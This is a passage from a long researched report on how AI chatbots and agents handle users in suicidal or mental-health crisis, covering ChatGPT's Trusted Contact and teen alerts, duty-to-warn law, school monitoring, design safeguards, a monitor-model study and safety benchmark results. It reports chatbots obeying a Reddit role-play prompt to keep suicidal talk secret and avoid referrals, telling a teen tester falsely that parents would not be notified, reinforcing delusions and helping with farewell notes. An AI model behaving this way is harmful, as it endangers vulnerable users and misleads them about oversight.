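Some weeks later, an automated system flags one of Ana's conversations as a sign of serious danger. (In May 2026 OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, now describes it as talk of suicide.) Ana sees a warning that her daughter may be notified, with suggestions for raising the subject herself. A small team of specially trained people then reads the conversation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree the danger may be serious, her daughter gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app.

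The message says only that suicide came up in a worrying way and encourages Ana's daughter to check in. It includes nothing Ana wrote. This protects Ana's privacy, but her daughter can't tell whether Ana described a plan or made a bleak joke that the software and the reviewers both misread.

The warning to Ana is honest and gives her a chance to ring her daughter before OpenAI's message arrives. But someone who wants to keep a secret can respond to such a warning by stopping typing. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a user can also switch to an account with no contact attached. She added that if the chosen person refuses the invitation, the refusal could cause stress.

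Even an hour, which is fast for a human review, is too slow for some crises. In a 2009 Austrian study of 82 people who had survived a suicide attempt, almost half said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide. An alert is much more likely to help people who think about suicide for weeks or months.

Few ChatGPT users may have the Trusted Contact feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter checked with an editor and several other ChatGPT users, none of whom had seen a prompt to set it up. A producer then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during the process. When she asked the voice version about Trusted Contact, it replied that she might be thinking of another app.

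OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" recommend it in typed conversations when a user seems suicidal. But users are least able to work through a settings menu at that point, and the chosen person still has to accept. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving figures.

Some people want an alert like this. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer groups for people with suicidal thoughts, said that members had asked to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. If Lockman is right, an opt-in alert will mostly protect people who already accept help.

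### Parents, other companies and the police

Parents have been able to get alerts about their teenagers since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The parent and teenager must first link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time. OpenAI said at the launch that trained staff would check these alerts too. The main difference from Trusted Contact is that the teenager can't nominate an aunt or a teacher instead of a parent.

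Other companies' arrangements vary widely. Character.AI, which hosts AI characters, offers links to crisis services. Hepburn reports in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log* that reaching them took several clicks in a first test and two in a later one. *Conversational AI Systems for Social Good* (2021) reports that in 2020 a shopping site's chatbot flagged a customer who seemed suicidal, and that help arrived in time.

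Detecting distress doesn't help a user if no one acts on it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Jonathan Gavalas's father filed after his son had long conversations with Google's Gemini and died by suicide. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. The claim has not yet been tested in court.

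OpenAI staff may refer a user to the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm, because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that switches on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates products for children, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch, but reports of the results seem to disagree on how many alerts were sent to parents. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports two. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account from the testers'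 side, reports four.

Both numbers are right. Common Sense Media's full assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), reports two alerts before the launch and two after it. The 450 prompts cover only the period after the launch.

| Test | Linked accounts | Amount of testing | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | One, age 13 | 990 prompts, 541 of them warranting a crisis resource | 2, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis disclosure |
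| After launch | One, age 13 | 450 prompts, 251 of them warranting a crisis resource | 2, each within an hour |
| Fresh accounts | More than a dozen | One conversation each, from under 5 minutes to an hour | None |

That account promptly produced one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. "Two in 450" makes this sound worse than it was, because a parent doesn't need 251 messages about one child. But the alerts did not include the time of the conversation, and no further alert came as the crisis talk continued.

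The results from the new accounts are much more worrying. Testers posed as four teenagers, each with a detailed history, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder within the first few exchanges. One wrote that she needed to make a plan to end her life and stick to it. No parent account received an alert, even after an hour.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. Testers used the free tier only after the launch, so this can't explain the results from the fresh accounts, which were on that tier, though alerts for eating disorders did not start until 10 September. OpenAI also disclosed that alerts take about three hours to start working on newly linked accounts, because it checks the parent's identity. "Could you imagine if we connected a teen to the wrong parent," a representative asked Tech Times UK. The company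 says it has committed to notifying parents in less than an hour once accounts are linked.

Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It doesn't say how many were in each group. The system sent no alerts for the accounts linked longer, which still counts against it because these disclosures were about as explicit as they could be.

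The testers concluded that alerts depend more on weeks of sensitive conversation than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but the accounts that produced alerts were paid and the new accounts were free, so the difference in tier might also explain the result. To settle the question, testers would need to compare old and new accounts on the same tier, all linked for at least a day.

One of the invented teenagers also shows that a missing alert isn't always a failure. "Amara", 14, lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. She urgently needed help from an adult, but an alert to a parent account in his name might have been the most dangerous response.

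When a parent isn't alerted, a teenager depends on what the chatbot itself recommends. Psychiatrists judged that 201 test prompts warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that referred the user to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%, while the share that encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

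Not all of those prompts called for a hotline, so the overall share matters less than the share for suicide and self-harm, which fell from 88% to 77%. The share for depression fell from 63% to 3%. The teen settings may not have caused these declines, because the underlying model could also have changed between July and September.

ChatGPT also told a tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, although parental notifications were on. A teenager who believed this and later learned that a parent had received an alert would have good reason not to confide in it again.

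### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, NPR reported. Much of it concerned recipes and job applications. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it about suicidal thoughts she did not share with her human therapist. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, said Rottenberg had at one point written that she would end her life after Thanksgiving.

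Scripps News' *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final* (2025) reported that Rottenberg's prompt told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals or outside help, and that the chatbot appeared to comply. But in the log, it sometimes recommended help. In one reply it praised her courage and gave her a long list of steps, including seeing a therapist, writing down emergency contacts and calling 988, the US crisis line. Reiley, her mother, thinks she found the bullet points easy to ignore. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

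Reiley's account differs from some reports that nobody knew Rottenberg was at risk. In December 2024 Rottenberg rang her parents and told them she had considered taking her life. They drove to collect her, and she persuaded them that the thought had passed. An alert could have told her parents that the danger was more serious and longer-lasting than she admitted.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached people who could help. She has also said the family can't know whether Sophie would otherwise have confided in a person. Trusted Contact, which launched 15 months after her death, might not have changed much, because someone who asks a chatbot for secrecy seems unlikely to turn on an alert. People who argue for alerts that don't depend on the user's consent therefore often cite her case.

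### Whether a chatbot should have to report

Reiley told Hepburn that a human therapist who heard a patient name a day and a method would have been ethically, and in many cases legally, obliged to act. OpenAI had no such obligation. The usual legal precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1970s California case in which a patient told a therapist he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Lior counts 29 US states that now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit a warning, and four that have neither.

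Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn for AI companies, covering conversations that automated systems have already flagged. The leading example is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 and discussed calling the police, but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of imminent danger. Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, where companies would warn the authorities or a designated relative.

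*Tarasoff* is about danger to other people. When the danger is to the patient, a therapist has several options short of reporting, such as agreeing a safety plan, seeing the patient more often or asking permission to ring a relative. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) argues that a clinician's decision to report is part of a wider set of duties, which include protecting privacy, acting in the patient's interest and meeting standards of care. A company with only the duty to report could break a confidence without having to provide any of the care that normally accompanies a clinician's decision to report.

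Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared conversations with chatbots to those with therapists, which are legally protected. The comparison supports some reporting as well as privacy. The law professor Ryan Calo responded that this protection does not necessarily hold when harm is pending, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026).

The strongest objection is that people will confide less. Reiley, who wants regulation, accepts that many people talk to chatbots because a chatbot "does not have the power to rat them out". Research on human therapy gives this some support. In 2020 Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber reported on 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all being put in hospital against their will.

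Similarly, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that *Tarasoff* laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn raised a state's homicide rate by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped disclosing violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Comparisons between states can't rule out other causes, and findings about homicide may not apply to suicide. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

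Suppose 1,000 suicidal users would confide in a chatbot, but a duty to report drives 300 of them away. The duty saves lives overall only if alerts about the other 700 do more good than the chatbot's encouragement to seek help would have done for the 300. Driving users away does little harm if chatbots are as easy to ignore as Reiley thinks, but a lot if a late-night conversation would have kept some of them alive until morning, and nobody has measured either effect.

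A duty to report could also change what companies look for. A company that had to report everything it noticed might choose to notice less, though Lior expects that courts would reject deliberate ignorance. A broad duty could instead encourage companies to watch everyone. Either way, they would handle very sensitive data. Hanson notes in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that some US states treat a conclusion about someone's mental state as protected health data, while nearly a dozen require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts.

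The case for a duty to alert others is strongest when a company's own reviewers have read a user's explicit plan and believe it. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, and doing nothing is hard to defend. The case for a general duty to find everyone at risk is much weaker, because of the false alarms it would produce.

### What an alert can set off

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". Anyone could sign up to get an email when a person they followed posted one. About 3,000 people did, and the app monitored well over a million accounts as a result. The people being monitored had not agreed to this and couldn't see who had signed up. Critics pointed out that a stalker or bully could use the app to learn when a target was most vulnerable.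 Samaritans suspended it after nine days and later closed it permanently.

Trusted Contact avoids that mistake because the person at risk chooses who is alerted. But that choice can become outdated, since a husband whom a patient trusted when choosing him may be the reason for a crisis months later. People in controlling relationships may not have chosen freely at all.

US schools have much more experience with alerts. Companies such as Gaggle scan what pupils write on school accounts and notify staff of signs of self-harm or violence. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including some that came from homework.

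In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of those pupils needed to be in hospital. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, reported in 2023 that school staff could describe pupils whom such software had helped, but that hardly any research had tested its accuracy or benefits.

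Monitoring can also reveal information unrelated to danger. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ+ pupils said that school monitoring had revealed, without consent, their own sexual orientation or gender identity or that of someone they knew. Among teachers, 44% said that police had contacted a pupil at their school because of the monitoring.

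Police visits carry their own risks. In 2017, Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal posts. A year later, it said it had prompted about 3,500 welfare checks, in which police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. It did not publish how many of the people visited had been in danger or what happened to them. Most such visits probably end without violence, but The Washington Post counted 178 people whom US police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after being called to help them.

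Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies and mental health experts, report that the risk of police violence is a particular concern for minority groups. They also report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalised against their will.

That fear has some basis. In 2025, economists compared people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom one doctor would have committed to hospital and another would not. Commitment nearly doubled their risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following three months. Some patients lost jobs or housing because of their stay. The finding doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would have admitted, but an AI system that sends more borderline cases to hospital would mostly add patients like those in the study.

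Even a mild false alarm can make someone confide less. If the agent takes Ana's joke about physiotherapy seriously and alerts her daughter, who arrives in tears, Ana may stop joking with the agent and also stop telling it when she is really frightened.

### What human review can correct

A reviewer can catch many of the software's false alarms, such as those set off by a novelist's draft, a song lyric or a pupil's essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector flagged 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 others. If reviewers judged nine in ten people in each group correctly, they would send alerts about 1,215 of the people at risk and 999 others, which would raise precision from 12% to 55%.

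The same review would increase the number of missed cases from 150 to 285, because reviewers would dismiss 135 people whom the software had correctly flagged. Reviewers also can't catch the 150 it never flagged, since they don't see those conversations. Hanson describes a test in which someone wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, and a language model took it as a philosophical question. Hanson suggests having people look at cases the software may miss. A company would then have to let its staff read unflagged conversations, which is a much greater intrusion.

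VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* points out that the people who review flagged content are not clinicians. They also lack much of the information a clinician would use. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past attempts are the strongest predictor of suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

Even with the history, the judgement would be uncertain. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation, so an alert can be out of date by the time a relative reads it.

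A reviewer also can't tell from a chat whether the chosen contact is kind, sober or awake. Most importantly, a reviewer who only reads the chat can't ask the user anything. Wilcox told NPR that she would like a person trained in suicide prevention to join the conversation and ask what is going on.

Crisis lines already work this way. OpenAI tells its users that a crisis-line listener will try to work with them before involving emergency services, and the 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to an emergency response. Its counsellors can wait because they can ask whether the caller has a plan and help the caller decide whom to ring. A Trusted Contact reviewer sees only a transcript and can only decide whether to send the message.

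## Safeguards in the design of the agent, and how well they work

Before anyone decides whether to alert Ana's daughter, the agent has collected data about Ana, guessed how she felt, commented on it and suggested something. Its developer could have reduced the risk at each step. Most of the proposed safeguards are easy to build and sound sensible, but researchers have tested very few of them on patients.

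| Step | Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | Separate consent for each use of data, an off switch, short storage | Unwanted monitoring | Mostly what users and experts say they want | Less context, so more misreadings |
| Comment | Ask, show the signal, let the user reject the reading | Suggested feelings, false reassurance | Experiments on labels, expert interviews | Longer or vaguer messages |
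| Suggestion | Several options including none, disclosed interests, no reward for engagement | Manipulation | Good on the harm, thin on the remedies | More to read, lost revenue |
| Over time | Capped prompts, breaks, tapering, encouragement of human contact | Alert fatigue, dependence | Complaints about too many messages | Some bad days go unnoticed |
| Crisis | Graded steps, a human on call | Missed cases, needless police visits | A trial in which staff read the chats | Staff time |
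| Every reply | A second model checks the text | Harmful replies | Many tests with simulated users | Computing, false alarms |

### Before the agent senses anything

Ana probably consented by tapping "I agree" on the day she left hospital, when she was sore and wanted to go home. That one tap covered the watch, the calendar and everything she types. Specific consent would mean asking her about each of these separately, and asking about collecting the data separately from using it. She might be glad to have the software monitor her pulse for signs of a complication, but not want it to discuss her mood. These extra questions would make the form longer, and people tend to tap through long forms. Leaving some of them until the relevant feature first comes up would help.

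An off switch works better with several settings. If the only choice is on or off, a patient who dislikes comments about her feelings has to give up her medicine reminders too. Ana should be able to stop the agent from speaking first while it still answers her questions, or stop it from reading the watch for a day. She isn't free to switch it off if doing so reduces her care, so she also needs the nurse's phone number on paper. The main risk is that patients may switch the agent off when they get worse, because people often withdraw then. The hospital could ask her in advance whether she would like a phone call if the agent stays off for a week.

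A developer can limit the data by deleting pulse readings after a few days and sending the hospital only the notes that Ana approves. An insurer or a thief can't misuse readings that no longer exist. But the agent may then misread her more often, since the PULSE system did much better when it could search a person's records than when it had a fixed summary. A developer can avoid part of this conflict by having the agent claim less. For example, software that only reports an unusual pulse doesn't need a month of location data.

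### Changing the comment

EmBot, the prototype that starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress, lets the user check the reading before the conversation begins. It works in four stages. In Detection, the app notifies the user of a stress event. In Feedback, the user can confirm the reading, reject it or explain what was happening. In Support, a language model starts a conversation based on the event and the user's answer. In Reflection, the user can look back over past events and conversations.

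In interviews lasting 45 to 60 minutes, Dongre and colleagues showed the app to 15 mental health experts, including clinicians, clinical researchers and computer scientists. The experts watched a walkthrough, tried the app or a mock-up of it, and discussed what could go wrong. Because the researchers simulated the stress readings, no expert experienced EmBot being wrong about them. The interviews therefore provide informed opinions about the design but no evidence about how patients would react to it.

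Several experts wanted the agent to explain what it had detected. One suggested the wording "I picked up a bit of stress, maybe your heart rate went up". Another wanted users to be able to ask whether the signal had come from their heart or from movement. The experts also preferred short follow-up questions, such as whether anything had happened, to long generic replies. They wanted the system to state clearly at the start what it cannot do, let users delete detected events and conversations, and provide links to crisis services.

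They also saw tensions that no setting would remove. Continuous sensing lets the agent respond to real events, but it becomes intrusive when detections lead to repeated prompts. Reaching out can seem caring, but doing so at a bad time may make people less receptive to the support that follows. A definite reading misrepresents ambiguous data, while a very cautious one may be of little use. The first expert's suggested wording doesn't resolve this last tension, because "a bit of stress" still presents a heart rate as a feeling.

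Letting users reject the agent's interpretation protects them only if they feel able to reject it. People in the experiment with skin conductance tended to defer to the system's description of them, so some users would probably confirm a wrong label. It is safer for the agent to ask how the morning is going before it offers any interpretation. If Ana says she is fine, the agent should drop the subject for the day.

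Here is how the message from Tuesday morning could look with these changes.

| Part of the message | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "You seem anxious today" | "Your pulse is 96 this morning. It's usually about 78, and your watch recorded five hours' sleep." |
| Possible causes | None | "Pain, coffee, stairs or worry could all do this, and the watch can't tell which." |
| Physical danger | Not mentioned | "If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call an ambulance now." |
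| Question | None | "How are you feeling?" |
| Suggestion | Postpone physiotherapy, message the nurse | None until she answers |

The new version follows the smart-ring study's advice to present bodily data as "a question, not a verdict", and it no longer risks attributing the symptoms of a blood clot to anxiety. But it is more than ten times as long as the original comment, so Ana might skip it, or the words "chest pain" might frighten her more than "anxious" did. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning patients to different wordings and asking how they feel before and after reading. It should also count how many understood when to call an ambulance.

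### Changing the suggestion

If Ana answers that her hip hurts, the agent could offer to ask the nurse about pain relief before the session, or suggest that she ask the physiotherapist for gentler exercises. It should also include a button of the same size for going to physiotherapy as planned, which was not one of the two actions in the original message. More options give her more control, but someone who has slept for only five hours may find two easier to weigh than six.

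The agent should also disclose who gains from its suggestions, but disclosure may not help. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even more exaggerated advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough to compensate. An AI model may not react to disclosure as those advisers did, but a patient who learns that an insurer pays for the app has the same difficulty deciding how much to discount its advice. Removing the conflict of interest therefore protects her better than disclosing it.

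The same goes for rewards. A developer who trains or judges an agent by how long people chat rewards it for keeping them chatting. Ana's hospital could instead judge its agent by whether patients attend physiotherapy and whether they later say its suggestions were right. Companies probably favour chat length partly because it is available at once, while these other results take weeks to collect.

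### Limits over weeks and months

A cap on messages is the simplest protection against alert fatigue. The experts who saw EmBot recommended capping alerts and sending fewer when the system detects that a user is losing interest. But if a strict cap allows one message a day and the agent uses it on a fast pulse at 9:40 in the morning, it can't respond to much worse distress that afternoon. The agent could instead require stronger evidence for each additional message and exempt emergencies from the cap.

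By October 2025, OpenAI had added reminders to ChatGPT to take a break during long sessions, and it encourages teenagers in particular to pause after extended use. The reminders make sense if the person has something better to do, which is less likely at four in the morning than in the afternoon. A frightened patient awake at that hour could read the reminder as a request to leave.

With planned tapering, the agent would end its support gradually, as a therapist plans the end of treatment. Ana's agent might check in every morning for two weeks, then twice a week, then only when she asks. Before each reduction, it could go over what helped her on earlier bad mornings so that she can use it on her own. This is a plausible way to address the loss of coping skills, but its value is unknown because that loss has hardly been measured. A fixed schedule would also suit some patients badly, since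 someone whose recovery stalls in the sixth week may need more contact just as the agent reduces it.

Encouraging human contact is the safeguard that companies now build in most often. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who preferred talking to AI. In it, the chatbot thanked the user, said it was there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", promised to be available at any time, and ended by asking why the conversations felt easier than talking to people. The question could uncover an obstacle, such as fear of being judged, but it also gives the user a reason to write back to the chatbot instead of ringing a friend. To find out which effect is stronger, a developer would have to measure how often users call and visit other people, because scoring the reply's wording doesn't measure that contact.

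The agent Auri combines several of these measures. Its designers presented it as a companion and ruled out romance. Qin and colleagues describe a monitor that first looks for keywords and then passes the conversation to several language-model classifiers, which look for extreme emotion, danger and over-dependence. If they find any, the system adds instructions to the model's prompt to reassure the user, remind them that decisions are theirs and refer them to a professional. The trial compared Auri as a whole with a simpler chatbot, so it can't show how much the monitor contributed.

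### A human on call

In a crisis, a graded response starts with the step that leaves the person most in control. The agent might first ask directly about suicide, then offer a helpline, then offer to connect the person with someone on duty. Alerting a contact chosen in advance, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, comes later, and emergency services come last unless the danger is immediate. Each step needs a real person available to respond. If a hospital's duty nurse goes home at six, for example, the agent must tell patients so.

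The best evidence on what a human can catch comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, published in 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth. The trial had 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to Therabot and 104 were on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, far more than in the waiting-list group.

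Staff read Therabot's conversations after the messages had gone out. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four participants, though some people may have needed more than one.

The 13 corrections were for errors by a system that its developers had built specifically for treatment and refined for years. Staff caught the errors only after a participant could have read them, so the monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. The monitoring was also labor-intensive. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours each on average, so staff had over 600 hours of conversation to check, and they intervened 28 times. At the same rate per user, a health service with 10,000 users would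 need about 2,600 interventions.

Staff monitored Therabot for every participant who used it, so the trial supports using the chatbot with staff oversight but doesn't show that it would be safe alone. A hospital that cited these results but cut the staff to save money would be using an untested treatment. The trial also compared Therabot with a waiting list, which doesn't show how much of the improvement came from receiving any attention at all.

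### Software that checks the software

Developers can have a second model read each reply before the user sees it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 in this role to detect parasocial relationships. The term dates from the 1950s and refers to one-sided attachments to a character or performer. After every message, from the user or the chatbot, the evaluator read the whole conversation so far and judged five times whether a parasocial relationship had formed. The researchers compared three rules for when to block the conversation.

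The test used 30 conversations written by Claude. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a chatbot that only flattered the user, and ten showed neither.

| Rule for blocking | Parasocial, blocked | Flattering only, blocked | Neither, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judgements positive | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three positive | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one positive | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

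The strictest rule classified every test conversation correctly, usually within the first few messages. But with no false alarms in 20 harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, and with all ten parasocial conversations detected, the true sensitivity could be as low as about 74%. Claude also both wrote and evaluated the test conversations, and a model may recognise its own idea of a parasocial conversation more easily than a real one. The researchers chose the strictest rule as their main one partly because the evaluator can catch a conversation it missed when it checks again a message or so later. Checking again doesn't help if the evaluator misses the same kind of conversation every time.

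The five repeated checks used about ten times as much computing as an ordinary chatbot. The more important gap is that the researchers considered blocking or rewriting a reply only in principle, so nobody knows how a lonely person would react if a companion chatbot suddenly stopped mid-conversation.

### OpenAI's scores and the clinicians' disagreement

A developer can also train the main model to reply better and then test it on difficult conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI announced large gains after working with more than 170 clinicians. The automated scores below show the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards. Clinicians separately compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

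| Subject | August 2025 model | October 2025 model | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |

The automated scores imply that failures fell by 94%, 89% and 61%. The clinicians also found an improvement, but a much smaller one. Part of the gap may come from the different starting points, since the clinicians weren't comparing the new model with the August one. Part may also come from the graders, since language models marked the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *CounselBench* (2025), which hired 100 mental health professionals to rate replies, found that language models overrated replies and missed safety concerns that the professionals had spotted.

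The August scores were also low partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would do somewhat better on those cases. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each reply is either desirable or undesirable, and each clinician judges it correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is q² + (1 − q)². A rate of 71% to 77% implies that q is between about 82% and 87%. A single clinician would therefore rate only about 82% to 87% of a perfect model's replies as desirable.

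A score of 97% therefore means that a language model applying OpenAI's rules approved of 97% of the replies, not that any given clinician would. The clinicians' judgements may be even less consistent than their rate of agreement suggests, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report what share its clinicians approved, so readers can't calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

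None of this can account for a rise from 27% to 92%, but it does make a difference of three or four percentage points between two models hard to interpret. The companies' more recent results mostly show differences of about that size.

### Results from 2026

The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of the gains made in October 2025. OpenAI reported that it scored 88.3% on psychosis and mania, compared with 94.4% for the October model on the same version of the test. The score on emotional reliance fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. A patient who found the chatbot safe one month might have been using a somewhat worse one the next, without any notice.

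OpenAI has since moved to longer tests in which another model plays a difficult user and responds to the chatbot's messages. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model), gives the share of the chatbot's messages in these tests that broke no rule.

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
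| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The fall in the self-harm score was statistically significant, but OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the mismatch. The self-harm score of 90% is the share of replies without a violation, and the share of whole conversations without one could be much lower. If failures were independent, only about 35% of conversations with ten replies would contain no violation, compared with 71% for the June model. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share is likely to be higher. The test cases were deliberately hard, and the model was tested without the extra safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT.

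The next generation seems to have recovered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the tests for teenagers, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and improved significantly in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI trains the model not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

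Anthropic's models have performed similarly unevenly. In an earlier test, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests. Anthropic found some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation there. Opus 5 did about as well as its predecessor on user wellbeing, though Anthropic noted that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed, and the system prompt again improved its handling of harmful requests.

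A fix in Anthropic's system prompt protects people who use Anthropic's own website. But a hospital that builds an agent on the same model writes its own system prompt, and it may not know which of Anthropic's instructions protect users.

Independent testers have begun to check such claims across companies. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the largest such test in August 2026. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and more often helped users reach human support. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o,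 Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining problems tended to arise when the model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. An agent that detects distress and can also send messages and change a calendar is built for practical tasks, so this weakness matters more for it than for a chatbot that only talks.

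Transluce also found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the developer interface. This suggests that the apps don't add much other protection, although particular instructions may still have helped particular models.

*K-Bench* (2026) concluded that current models can perform remarkably well in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns in which the danger emerges gradually. It checked its simulated patients against real conversations between people and AI. It covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, whereas Transluce found wide differences between models on delusions and mania, so the two findings can both be right.

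A model can avoid every harmful sentence by declining to talk, so *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) treats refusals as a safety problem in their own right. It compared 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health and found the leading models statistically tied. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents a test, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's October 2026 report on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* includes both this test and the one with simulated users.

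These tests measure how a model responds to what a user brings up, but Ana hadn't brought up anything. An agent built on the highest-scoring model in any of them could still decide, based on a watch reading, to tell her that she seemed anxious, and this wouldn't affect the model's score.

### A standard for emulated empathy

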